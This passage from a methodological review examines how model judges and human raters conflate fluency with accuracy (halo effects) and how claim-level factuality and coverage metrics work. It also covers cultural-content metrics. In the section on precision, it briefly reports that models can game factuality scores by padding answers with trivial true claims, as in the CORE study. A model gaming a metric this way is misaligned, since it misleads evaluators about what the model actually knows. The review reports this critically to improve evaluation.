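If the experts measured F and A perfectly, residual halo would be about 0.59 in the first case above and 0 in the second. But experts make mistakes, so some of the true relationship between fluency and accuracy remains in the residuals and makes the halo look larger than it is.

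Without experts, it is tempting to use the rater's own overall rating instead. Landy and colleagues proposed this in 1980, as the Center for Effective Organizations at the University of Southern California describes. The calculation is a partial correlation:

(r_FA − r_FO × r_AO) / √((1 − r_FO²) × (1 − r_AO²)),

where r_FA is the correlation between the fluency and accuracy scores, and r_FO and r_AO are their correlations with the overall rating. If r_FA is 0.60 and the other two are 0.75, the result is only 0.09, so nearly all of the relationship seems to have been halo. But good texts deserve high overall ratings, so the calculation subtracts real quality along with the halo. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) and *Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) both make this objection, and it is a strong one.

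Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that researchers disagreed about how to define rating errors such as halo, and even more about which statistics to use for them. "Halo" can therefore refer to different calculations in different papers.

### When nearly every text is fluent

A low correlation between fluency and accuracy may seem to show that raters keep the two apart. But if nearly every text gets 5 out of 5 for fluency, the fluency scores barely vary and can't correlate strongly with anything. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the relationship is linear and equally tight throughout, then

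restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the correlation in the full range of texts and u is the fraction of the original spread (standard deviation) that remains. Suppose that r is 0.60 among texts of all kinds, and a researcher keeps only the smoothest, whose fluency varies a quarter as much. Then u = 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.18, although the raters have not changed how they score.

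Correcting for unreliability is a poor remedy, because the reliability of the fluency score falls too. If it drops to 0.05 and the accuracy score's reliability is 0.70, the formula divides the observed correlation by 0.19, which would turn a chance correlation of 0.10 into 0.53.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a reliability figure can depend on the texts being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 180 of the 210 answers produced usable verdicts. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a reliability statistic that is high when answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so it described the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability.

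In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. Repeated mistakes can also raise KR-20. The judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, and KR-20 was 0.52, compared with an average of 0.47 if the errors had been scattered at random. A halo effect could also raise KR-20, since a judge that gives one answer undeserved credit on many points looks consistent.

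Zhu advises calculating every such statistic on correct verdicts too, and reporting how much the texts vary. With one judge and one prompt, a researcher can't separate the judge's errors from the properties of the texts, and so needs correct verdicts or several wordings of the prompt. Running the same prompt again measures only random variation between runs. Zhu tested only one judge, but the argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on which model does the scoring.

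A wide range of texts can make agreement look better than it would be on ordinary texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people with model judges on 300 responses chosen to cover a wide range of scores, and it warns that the agreement figures reflect that choice.

### Averages for systems and scores for single texts

The correlation between two scores can also change greatly when researchers average each system's scores over many texts, as leaderboards do. Stronger models tend to be both more fluent and more accurate, so their averages may rise together even if fluency is a poor guide to accuracy among any one model's answers.

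Suppose that 20% of the variation in each score comes from differences between systems and 80% from differences between texts by the same system. Fluency and accuracy correlate at 0.9 between systems but at only 0.1 within them. For single texts, the correlation is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Averaging over 100 texts per system divides the within-system part by 100:

(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.008 × 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.008) = 0.87.

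Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.87 shows that more fluent systems tend to be more accurate. Someone deciding whether to believe a single fluent answer needs the 0.26, or the 0.1 if they know which system wrote it. The multitrait-multimethod matrix in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* compares questionnaire scores across 25 models, so it can show whether traits differ between models but not whether a judge can separate two qualities in a single response.

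Judges can also agree much more about systems than about single texts, as in Song, Zheng and Xu's experiment. This matters when a developer uses a judge to choose the best of several answers from one model, because differences between systems don't help with that choice. Zhu cites work by Eddie Landesberg showing that a judge's overall agreement with people can be a poor guide to how well it makes such choices.

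### Making fluency and truth vary separately

The most direct way to distinguish a real correlation between fluency and truth from a halo effect is to use texts in which the two are uncorrelated. A researcher writes four versions of each text: fluent and true, fluent and false, clumsy and true, and clumsy and false. Half of the fluent texts and half of the clumsy ones are then true, so fluency doesn't predict truth. The table gives invented average scores from 1 to 5.

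| Version | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, true | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Fluent, false | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Clumsy, true | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Clumsy, false | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Each effect is the difference between two averages. For the accuracy score:

effect of truth = (4.5 + 4.0)/2 − (3.3 + 1.6)/2 = 4.25 − 2.45 = 1.8

effect of fluency = (4.5 + 3.3)/2 − (4.0 + 1.6)/2 = 3.9 − 2.8 = 1.1

The raters do respond to truth, but fluent wording adds 1.1 points to the accuracy score, which it should not affect. For the fluency score, the effect of fluency is 4.6 − 1.9 = 2.7 and the effect of truth is 3.4 − 3.1 = 0.3. The halo effect therefore comes mainly from fluency raising the accuracy score. Across the four versions, the two scores correlate at 0.60, although fluency and truth are unrelated in these texts.

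The design can also show whether fluency hides errors. A false claim lowers a clumsy text's accuracy score by 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4 points but a fluent text's by only 4.5 − 3.3 = 1.2. If fluency added a fixed bonus, the two penalties would be equal. Here fluency halves the penalty, so subtracting a fixed bonus from every fluent text would not correct the scores.

These results help to interpret scores for ordinary texts, where fluency and truth may really go together. Suppose that 80% of fluent texts and 50% of clumsy ones are true. Their average accuracy scores would be

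fluent: 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 4.26

clumsy: 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.80.

Of the 1.46-point difference, 1.10 points would remain if the fluent texts were true only half the time, so that part is a halo effect. The other 0.36 points arise because the fluent texts are more often true.

The four versions have to differ only in the intended ways, which is hard to achieve. Clumsy wording can garble a sentence so badly that a careful rater can't tell what it claims. A lower accuracy score would then be fair, but the calculation would wrongly count it as halo. Researchers can check for this by asking other readers to restate each claim before anyone scores it. Each rater should also see only one version of each text, since comparing all four would make the planted error easy to find.

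## Whether the dimensions come apart in judged outputs

Researchers have applied several of these tests to real scores, mostly from model judges. Scores for different dimensions tend to rise and fall together, sometimes so closely that one number could almost replace them. But part of this correlation comes from how the researchers chose and averaged the texts, and human judges' scores for different dimensions are also strongly correlated.

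### Five criteria and almost one ranking

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users. A model judge compares each system's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The researchers had four judges compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They instructed the judges not to mix the criteria.

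For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart.

However, these correlations compare rankings of whole systems. The 11 systems ranged from a version of GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that struggles to write a coherent paragraph. Almost any measure of quality would put GPT-4 near the top and OPT-125M near the bottom. For 11 systems,

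rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (11 × (11² − 1)).

Suppose the correctness and style rankings are identical except that five separate pairs of neighbouring systems are swapped. Ten systems then differ by one rank, and the rank correlation is still 1 − 60/1,320 = 0.95. Two criteria can therefore correlate above 0.93 and still put many neighbouring systems in different orders.

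The rubric also gave the judges reasons to link the criteria. It defines correctness to include having no typos and following style instructions, and it states that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Conciseness scores did diverge from scores on the other criteria, perhaps because a judge can see how long an answer is without knowing whether it is true. But conciseness had little influence on the overall verdict.

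Scores for correctness, completeness and style were also highly consistent across questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 or more. Zhu notes that clustered errors can also raise alpha, so this consistency doesn't show that the judges were accurate.

### Rebuilding the verdict from the scores

If a judge follows its rubric, its scores for the separate criteria should largely determine its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this by fitting an equation to each judge's output:

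verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

Adding squares and products of the scores explained only slightly more of the variation in verdicts. The table shows how much remained unexplained.

| Judge | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60–61% | 52% |
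| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87–90% | 71% |

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the prompt instructed judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request, and a single equation can't capture that. But the weights matter only when an answer is better on some criteria and worse on others, since any sensible weighting favours an answer that is better on all five. DeepSeek must therefore have often given such mixed scores, or have given verdicts that had little to do with its scores. Either would be a serious fault, and the ranking of systems doesn't show it.

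When run without reasoning, DeepSeek also failed to give a readable score in 13% to 21% of cases, which the researchers counted as ties. This adds noise, but probably not enough to explain the 90% figure.

When Feuer and colleagues converted verdicts into Elo ratings, the share of variation explained by the five criteria rose to 99.8%. They argue that Elo ratings hide the judges' uncertainty. The share may also be high simply because the fit had few data points, only about 11 if it used one rating per system. Five random predictors would explain about half of the variation among 11 points, and the version that adds squares and products of the criteria has 20 terms, enough to fit any 11 points perfectly.

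In *What makes the whole?* (ICML 2026), Bhat and Varma found that scores for separate traits explained much more of the variation in overall scores than they had in the Arena-Hard study. The share ranged from 75.5% to 93.4% across four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The highest share in the Arena-Hard study was close to that range, at 74% for GPT-4o mini.

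A judge can produce such figures without assessing any trait. Suppose that it forms a general impression and reports it as the overall score. It then gives four trait scores that each correlate at 0.8 with the impression and are otherwise random. Any two trait scores correlate at 0.8² = 0.64, and together the four explain

4 × 0.64 / (1 + 3 × 0.64) = 0.88

of the variation in the overall score. That is well within the range Bhat and Varma report, although the trait scores contain only the general impression and noise.

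Their other results suggest that something like this may be happening. They ranked the traits by how much each mattered to each judge and compared the rankings with people's. Kendall's tau was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Even at 0.20, judges and people agree on which of two traits matters more only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bhat and Varma also damaged one trait at a time in the texts and found that a judge whose overall score is easy to rebuild does not necessarily respond to the damage.

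The low agreement on how the traits rank may be partly noise. When trait scores rise and fall together, a regression can't reliably identify which trait matters most. The damaged texts don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

Rubric structure accounted for 38.4% of the variation in how judges combined their scores, while the choice of judge model accounted for only 2.2%. Someone who wants more distinct scores should probably rewrite the rubric before changing the judge, although four models are a small sample.

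### Judges and trained raters on the same essays

Human raters show halo too, so a fair assessment of model judges compares them with people. Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, with 12 judges and 2,377 essays, and fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. To measure halo, Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's overall level, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then correlated the prediction errors across criteria.

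The planned comparison used different essays for judges and people. The judges scored Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on the exam's five official criteria. The human figures came from trained raters who had scored traits of English essays from sets 7 and 8. Sunkavalli later had 11 of the judges score those English essays on the same traits.

| Essays | Halo in judges | Halo in trained raters |
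|---|---|---|
| Portuguese for judges, English for people | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.26 (mean 0.15) |
| English set 7 for both | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 for both | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, judges seemed to show more halo than people, by just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But on the same essays and traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

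The planned comparison probably misled because the two rubrics differ. If the Brazilian criteria overlap more than the English traits do, anyone who uses them will seem to show more halo. The human scores for the Brazilian essays support this explanation. Their residual halo was 0.48, higher than that of every judge but one. (These scores came from public essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them.)

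The later comparison has its own weakness in that it may flatter the judges. The human raters' figures for the English essays rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 only because the calculation now included the judges; the raters' scores hadn't changed. This is probably because the 11 judges outnumber the two human raters and so largely determine each essay's estimated level. If the judges score an essay as average and a human rater scores it as good on every trait, the calculation treats the rater's higher scores as halo, even when the rater is right.

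Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, partly because the figures depend so much on how they are calculated, and partly because the check came only after the planned result was known. Sunkavalli ran it after a reviewer objected to the different essays, and acknowledges that the opposite result might not have prompted a check. A replication with a plan fixed in advance would be more convincing.

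The audit also shows that a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its halo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro both correlated at 0.51 with the human scores for the Brazilian essays, but their halo was 0.15 and 0.38, respectively. Nova 2 Lite agreed with people better than its predecessor did (a weighted kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.18), but its halo was almost twice as high, which a developer who checked only agreement would have missed.

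### Identical scores for truth and depth

The most extreme overlap is in the Igbo benchmark, where the human rater, a linguist, gave each of the 1,415 answers the same score for truth (epistemic fidelity) as for depth (representational richness). The total out of 8 therefore combines only three separate scores, and the shared score for truth and depth is counted twice.

The same linguist often gave an output full marks for language and none for content, so the overlap is between two aspects of content, accuracy and depth.

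Uzor and colleagues argue that the identical scores reflect the nature of cultural knowledge. They hold that an answer must be true before it can earn any credit for depth, because all the detail in an elaborate account of a nonexistent custom rests on a false premise.

That explains why false answers got 0 for both, but not why true answers always got the same score for both, since a gate wouldn't guarantee a true answer any marks for depth. All 46 of the Gemini 2.0 Flash answers that the linguist rated fully correct also got full marks for depth, although the instructions limited answers to two to four sentences. If each correct answer independently had a 90% chance of deserving full marks for depth, the chance that all 46 did would be 0.9⁴⁶, or less than 1%.

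A simpler explanation is that the linguist made one judgement about knowledge and entered it for both dimensions. The benchmark encourages this by describing the two together as tests of how deep and true the knowledge is. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one rater makes their conclusions about these dimensions less certain.

The rubric allows an answer to receive different scores for truth and depth. When Gemini used it to grade the other models' answers, the averages were 0.57 for truth and 0.51 for depth. A gap that large means at least 30 of the 1,238 answers received different scores on the two dimensions. But Gemini was a poor judge of Igbo knowledge, so these differences may not reflect real differences in depth.

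Uzor and colleagues propose a test that includes both accurate but sparse answers and elaborate but wrong ones. The table applies it to the proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, using two invented answers. Each cell shows the expected score for truth, then for depth.

| Answer | Truth is a gate for depth | The rater enters one judgement twice | The dimensions are independent |
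|---|---|---|---|
| "The extended family comes first." | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| "The family sits around one bowl, and everyone from the youngest child to the oldest uncle takes an identical share, so that envy never enters the house." | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

The sparse answer matters more, because the elaborate one would score 0 for both truth and depth under either the gate or the single judgement. The test would also need several raters, ideally with different people scoring truth and depth, so that nobody could copy one score into the other column.

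### Quality and cultural alignment

If well-written texts also get higher cultural scores, the quality of the writing may be influencing those scores. Correlating the two ratings across many texts is an obvious check, but the main studies of cultural text don't report it.

Ochieng and colleagues could not have measured how fluency relates to cultural alignment in their African stories, because raters gave each story a single score for cultural alignment and none for fluency or writing quality. The raters also filled in a checklist about their overall experience of the story, but Ochieng and colleagues don't relate it to the alignment score in their results. The Mozambican stories show only that fluent text can score low on cultural alignment, since they were in fluent Portuguese and averaged 24.5 out of 100.

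Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers about Arab customs from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy. They don't report correlations between these dimensions either, but they publish average scores for three small open models in their original form and after each of eight kinds of further training. The correlations below come from those 27 sets of averages.

| Dimensions | English | Arabic |
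|---|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness and general quality | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |
| Cultural appropriateness and literacy | 0.39 | 0.54 |

General quality and cultural appropriateness were almost the same measure here, while literacy was clearly different. One version of the Qwen model scored slightly higher in Arabic for both cultural appropriateness and general quality, even though its literacy score fell from 3.98 to 2.60. This suggests that GPT-4o based the first two scores mainly on the behaviour the answer recommended.

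Training on culturally preferred answers could also have improved quality and appropriateness together, in which case even a perfect judge would find a high correlation. Averages for whole models can't separate these explanations. GPT-4o didn't always score the two dimensions similarly, though, and gave Claude Sonnet 4's Arabic answers an average of 4.87 for cultural appropriateness but only 4.36 for general quality. The correlation across single answers, which would show how much good writing helps a culturally wrong answer, is unknown.

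### What remains after the overall score

High correlations can hide real differences between dimensions. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) gives an example from spoken English. About 80 trained raters had scored each of 130 learners on ten criteria and overall. Uehara built a separate measure of delivery from pauses, speech rate, the number of words between pauses and a speech recogniser's confidence in each word. It uses no human scores and doesn't assess whether the speech made sense.

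It still correlated at 0.68 to 0.77 with the human scores for every criterion Uehara lists, including those about content. Uehara then controlled for the raters' overall score to see how delivery relates to each criterion among speakers of similar overall ability. The table shows six of the criteria. In language tests, "accuracy" usually means correct grammar and word choice, not truth.

| Criterion | Correlation with delivery | After controlling for the overall score |
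|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.77 | +0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | +0.27 |
| Intelligibility | 0.74 | +0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Logicality | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Sophistication | 0.68 | −0.30 |

If the raters had only reported a general impression with random error, all the figures in the last column should be close to 0. With 130 speakers, chance would rarely produce a figure above about 0.17 or below about -0.17. The fluency and sophistication scores therefore contain different information, although the uncontrolled correlations make them look nearly interchangeable.

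Uehara reads too much into the negative figures in concluding that delivery "actively diverges" from content once overall ability is removed. Controlling for an overall score that closely follows the criteria makes some negative figures almost inevitable. If the overall score were simply the average of fluency and sophistication, for example, then among speakers with the same overall score, those with higher fluency would have to have lower sophistication. The order of the criteria is more informative, and it makes sense, with fluency at the top and the criteria about content at the bottom.

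The results don't show whether the raters gave fluent speakers too much credit for content. Learners who speak smoothly usually know more English, so they may also say more sophisticated things. Averaging the scores of 80 raters doesn't remove any shared preference for smooth delivery.

Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, found a similar mix of overlap and separation in people's ratings of written text. German speakers, instructed to ignore the content as far as possible, rated 45 machine translations and 40 automatic summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated". Factor analysis grouped the pairs into four dimensions for each kind of text.

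One dimension accounted for 53% of the variation in the ratings of translations and 54% in the ratings of summaries. For summaries, it combined the ratings of how precise, complete, coherent and logical a text was. How simple or complicated a text seemed was a separate dimension for both translations and summaries.

The four dimensions look more distinct than the original ratings were because Pham and colleagues dropped adjective pairs that belonged to more than one dimension or fitted none well. This left eight pairs for each kind of text. In each set, two of the four dimensions consist of a single pair, so the evidence that those two are separate is weak.

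The main dimension is also hard to classify as language or content. "Complete" and "precise" normally describe what a text says, but the raters were supposed to judge how it was written. One summary describes a hymn writer as famous for being the first ambassador of the "Chinese People's Republic of China". The claim is almost certainly invented, yet the summary averaged 3.5 out of 6 on the dimension that covers logic and coherence. A garbled summary about the Meskhetians, a people from Georgia, got 2.3. These scores are fair given the instructions to ignore content, but a user who saw only a high score for "logic" could easily mistake it for praise of the content.

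### One call for all dimensions or one for each

When a judge scores every dimension in one response, each score it writes can influence the next. Sunkavalli tested whether separate calls reduce this effect. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test wasn't part of the registered plan, so *LLM Judges as Raters* labels it exploratory.

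A fall in halo doesn't necessarily mean better scores, because random noise also weakens correlations. In a simple model,

residual halo = shared variation / (shared variation + unshared variation).

If the shared variation stayed the same, the unshared variation would have to become about 2.4 times as large for halo to fall from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls might add some noise, but probably not that much, so at least part of the improvement is likely real. Comparing each separate score with expert scores for the same criterion would show whether it is.

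Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring criteria separately, but only three of them: correctness, conciseness and style. The systems' ratings changed dramatically, but their order stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria at once didn't cause the overlap they had found. This is weak evidence, because systems that differ as much as GPT-4 and OPT-125M should stay in the same order under most changes in method. A stable order also doesn't show whether the correctness and style scores for a single answer became less alike.

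The two experiments are therefore compatible. One call may be enough to rank very different systems, but there is more reason to use separate calls when checking whether a particular essay is weak in argument or only in grammar. Because the ratings themselves changed so much, scores from the two methods shouldn't share a pass mark or a leaderboard.

Separate calls remove the influence of one score on another, but the judge still reads the whole text each time, including its polished prose.

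## Measuring content directly, and adjusting for style

Evaluators can reduce the influence of good prose by splitting a text into individual claims before anyone judges it. A claim such as "The ceremony has three rounds" has little style that could sway a checker. Evaluators can also have people judge the whole text and then adjust the scores statistically for style.

### Checking one claim at a time

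Many current methods descend from the one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore* and tested on biographies. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into short claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia.
3. Label each claim as supported or not supported.
4. Calculate precision = supported claims / all claims.

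A model's FActScore is the share of its claims that are supported, averaged over the requests it answers. The text is split into claims because a sentence can be partly true. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human annotators found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These figures are for 2023 models and are now out of date.

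Language models can split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the original text, and the model had missed three others. Another 13 extracted claims were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. For example, a checker can't verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it refers to.

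### How often the checkers are wrong

Min and colleagues also automated the checking and reported an error under 2%. That is the error in a model's overall score, where opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and a checker rejects eight true claims and accepts eight false ones. The score is still 60%, although the checker got 16 claims wrong.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three automated checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with people on 70% of the claims. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, agreed on 84%. The researchers' own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and then searches Google once for any claim still unsupported, agreed on 89%. FActScore did worst mainly because it uses a single Wikipedia page. For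 example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about Lanny Flaherty, an actor, didn't mention it.

A checker's overall agreement with human labels can be misleading when most claims are true. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on sentences from long model-written answers that people had already fact-checked. One version, using GPT-4o mini, labelled 79% of the sentences correctly. It recognised 94.5% of the supported sentences but only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. These figures imply that about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved every sentence would have been about as accurate.

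Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the two recognition rates, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%. The version above scores 55%. When the researchers had the checker rewrite unresolved claims and search again, it caught 52% of the unsupported sentences, and its balanced accuracy rose to 70%. Giving it more search results at the start, without the second search, made it slightly worse.

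The finished method, also called ElementCheck, checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones. The table shows averages over three sets of texts, two of them about specialised science. Coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict.

| Checker | Model it used | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| FastFact | GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 59.1% |
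| VeriScore | GPT-4o mini | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| ElementCheck | GPT-5.1 | 86.8% | 65.2% |
| ElementCheck | Qwen3-235B | 93.6% | 70.4% |

Even the best of these has an average error rate of about 30%. ElementCheck's lead over VeriScore with GPT-4o mini comes mostly from covering more sentences. On 2,468 sentences that both covered, they were equally good at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. SAFE's 53.5% isn't directly comparable with its 84% agreement on biographies, because the texts were different and approving true claims counts heavily towards raw agreement. Today's best models may be better checkers than any in the table.

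Such errors make models look more alike than they are. If p is the real share of supported claims, s the share of supported claims that the checker recognises, and n the share of unsupported claims that it catches, then

measured precision = s × p + (1 − n) × (1 − p).

Suppose that 80% of one model's claims are supported and 60% of another's. With s = 0.945 and n = 0.161, they score 92% and 90%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 2. With the second search (s = 0.889, n = 0.520), they score 81% and 73%. The measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by s + n − 1, provided the checker is equally reliable on both models' texts. That may not hold if one model words its false claims more plausibly. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial cues influence automatic factuality scores for summaries.

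### A perfect score for saying almost nothing

Precision has a more basic weakness, which better checkers can't fix. Here are two invented answers to the question of what happens at an Ethiopian coffee ceremony:

- **Smooth:** Ethiopia's coffee ceremony is a cherished social occasion. The host prepares the coffee, and guests drink it from cups while they talk together.
- **Informative:** The host roasts green beans in front of the guests, grinds them and boils them in a clay pot. She serves three rounds, and the third carries a blessing. The coffee plant first came to Ethiopia from Brazil.

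The smooth answer makes six claims, all true and nearly obvious, while the informative one makes seven, of which the one about Brazil is false. Suppose a good answer should include five points: roasting in front of the guests, the clay pot, the three rounds, the blessing, and the fact that each round is weaker than the last.

| Answer | Precision | Required points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 6/6 = 100% | 0/5 = 0% |
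| Informative | 6/7 = 86% | 4/5 = 80% |

A model can exploit this weakness deliberately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily passed 80% without conveying any real knowledge. Their remedy is to drop claims that follow from other claims and to favour informative ones, with

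weight of a claim = −log(probability of the claim, given obvious facts such as "Biden is a person").

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely on that basis has a weight of 0.05, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. This weighting stops a model from padding its score, but it doesn't show what the text left out.

Precision also favours short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short of them. But if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains about 4.8 times as many supported claims, so someone who wants to learn about the person might reasonably prefer it.

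Counting true claims isn't enough either, so an evaluator has to check for particular points. SAFE gives full marks for recall, its measure of completeness, once an answer reaches a set number of supported claims. If that number were six, both coffee answers would get full marks.

### Scoring the points a text should cover

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build the list of points automatically in *Beyond Precision*. Their program retrieves documents on the question, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for importance to the topic (i). In the version that weights both equally,

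weight of a fact = (r − 1)/4 + (i − 1)/4

weighted coverage = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts.

In the coffee example, suppose the first four points get 5 on both ratings, and the point about weaker rounds gets 3 and 2. The informative answer then covers 8 of 8.75 units of weight, or 91%.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for a mixed set of web topics, where GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and covered 7.2% of the facts. But on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models did better on coverage. The precision figures are also suspiciously low, at 6% to 14% for biographies. A claim counts as unsupported when the retrieved documents don't mention it, so precision partly depends on the search. Coverage does too, since a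 good answer scores lower if it includes different facts from the ones the search found.

Some omissions matter far more than others. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. In one altered answer, Geronimo is a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The table shows average percentage scores for questions with a single correct answer.

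| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Coverage of all points | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Coverage of vital points | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore essentially unchanged, but coverage of vital points fell by almost half. The altered answers had lost about a quarter of their claims, so the edits often removed more than one fact, which explains some of the drop in coverage.

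Wanner and colleagues also tried a strict rule, similar to gating, that flags an answer if even one vital claim is unsupported. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers but 45.0% of the originals. A corresponding rule for omissions flagged 68.1% of the answers with missing information and 54.3% of the originals. Some of the originals may have been faulty, but a rule that flags about half of ordinary answers isn't much use for finding the bad ones. The researchers had less success on open-ended requests, such as biographies, because it is unclear which facts the answer must include.

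### Counting cultural items

A program can measure cultural content by counting the dishes, books or clothes that a text mentions and checking where they come from. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask a model for short everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner, and collect 500 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o mini picks out these items, and a program looks them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item one identifier in all languages. A Chinese name and an English name for the same dish therefore count as one item.

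| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Share of items that are specific ("Kung Pao chicken", not "stir-fry") |
| Diversity | Number of different items |
| Culture specificity | Share of items that come from the country in the prompt |
| Culture consensus | Items named in both of two languages / items named in either |

These measures don't take the prose into account, and they can reveal patterns that a reader of a single text would miss. One model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 responses when asked in English for scenes about Americans and books. Consensus averaged between 0.11 and 0.21 for the seven models, so the same request in two languages produced mostly different items.

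But MAKIEval doesn't check what the text says about an item. For example, it would give full credit to the text in *JuICE* about a pizza cone filled with *capcay*, because it names a specific Indonesian dish. A set of stories in which every Mexican eats tacos would get a perfect score for culture specificity. More diversity isn't clearly better either. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, at 37 items, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, at 15.

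The method also covers only concrete things, so it misses manners, beliefs and forms of address. The researchers dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote so poorly in them. That was sensible, but it leaves out languages in which the models' cultural knowledge may be weakest.

### Marking cultural errors

Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) look for mistakes instead of counting items. They trained a model, *ExCAM*, to read a request and its answer, mark any cultural errors, and give each a type, a severity and an explanation. The score drops by 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. The training data come from nine existing benchmarks whose answers people had checked. For faulty examples, the researchers used wrong quiz options or had a model insert errors.

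On a test set in which half the examples contained errors, the better version approved 87% of the error-free examples and flagged 72% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 68% for the best untrained open model. In a smaller comparison, it also beat GPT-5 on six of the nine benchmarks.

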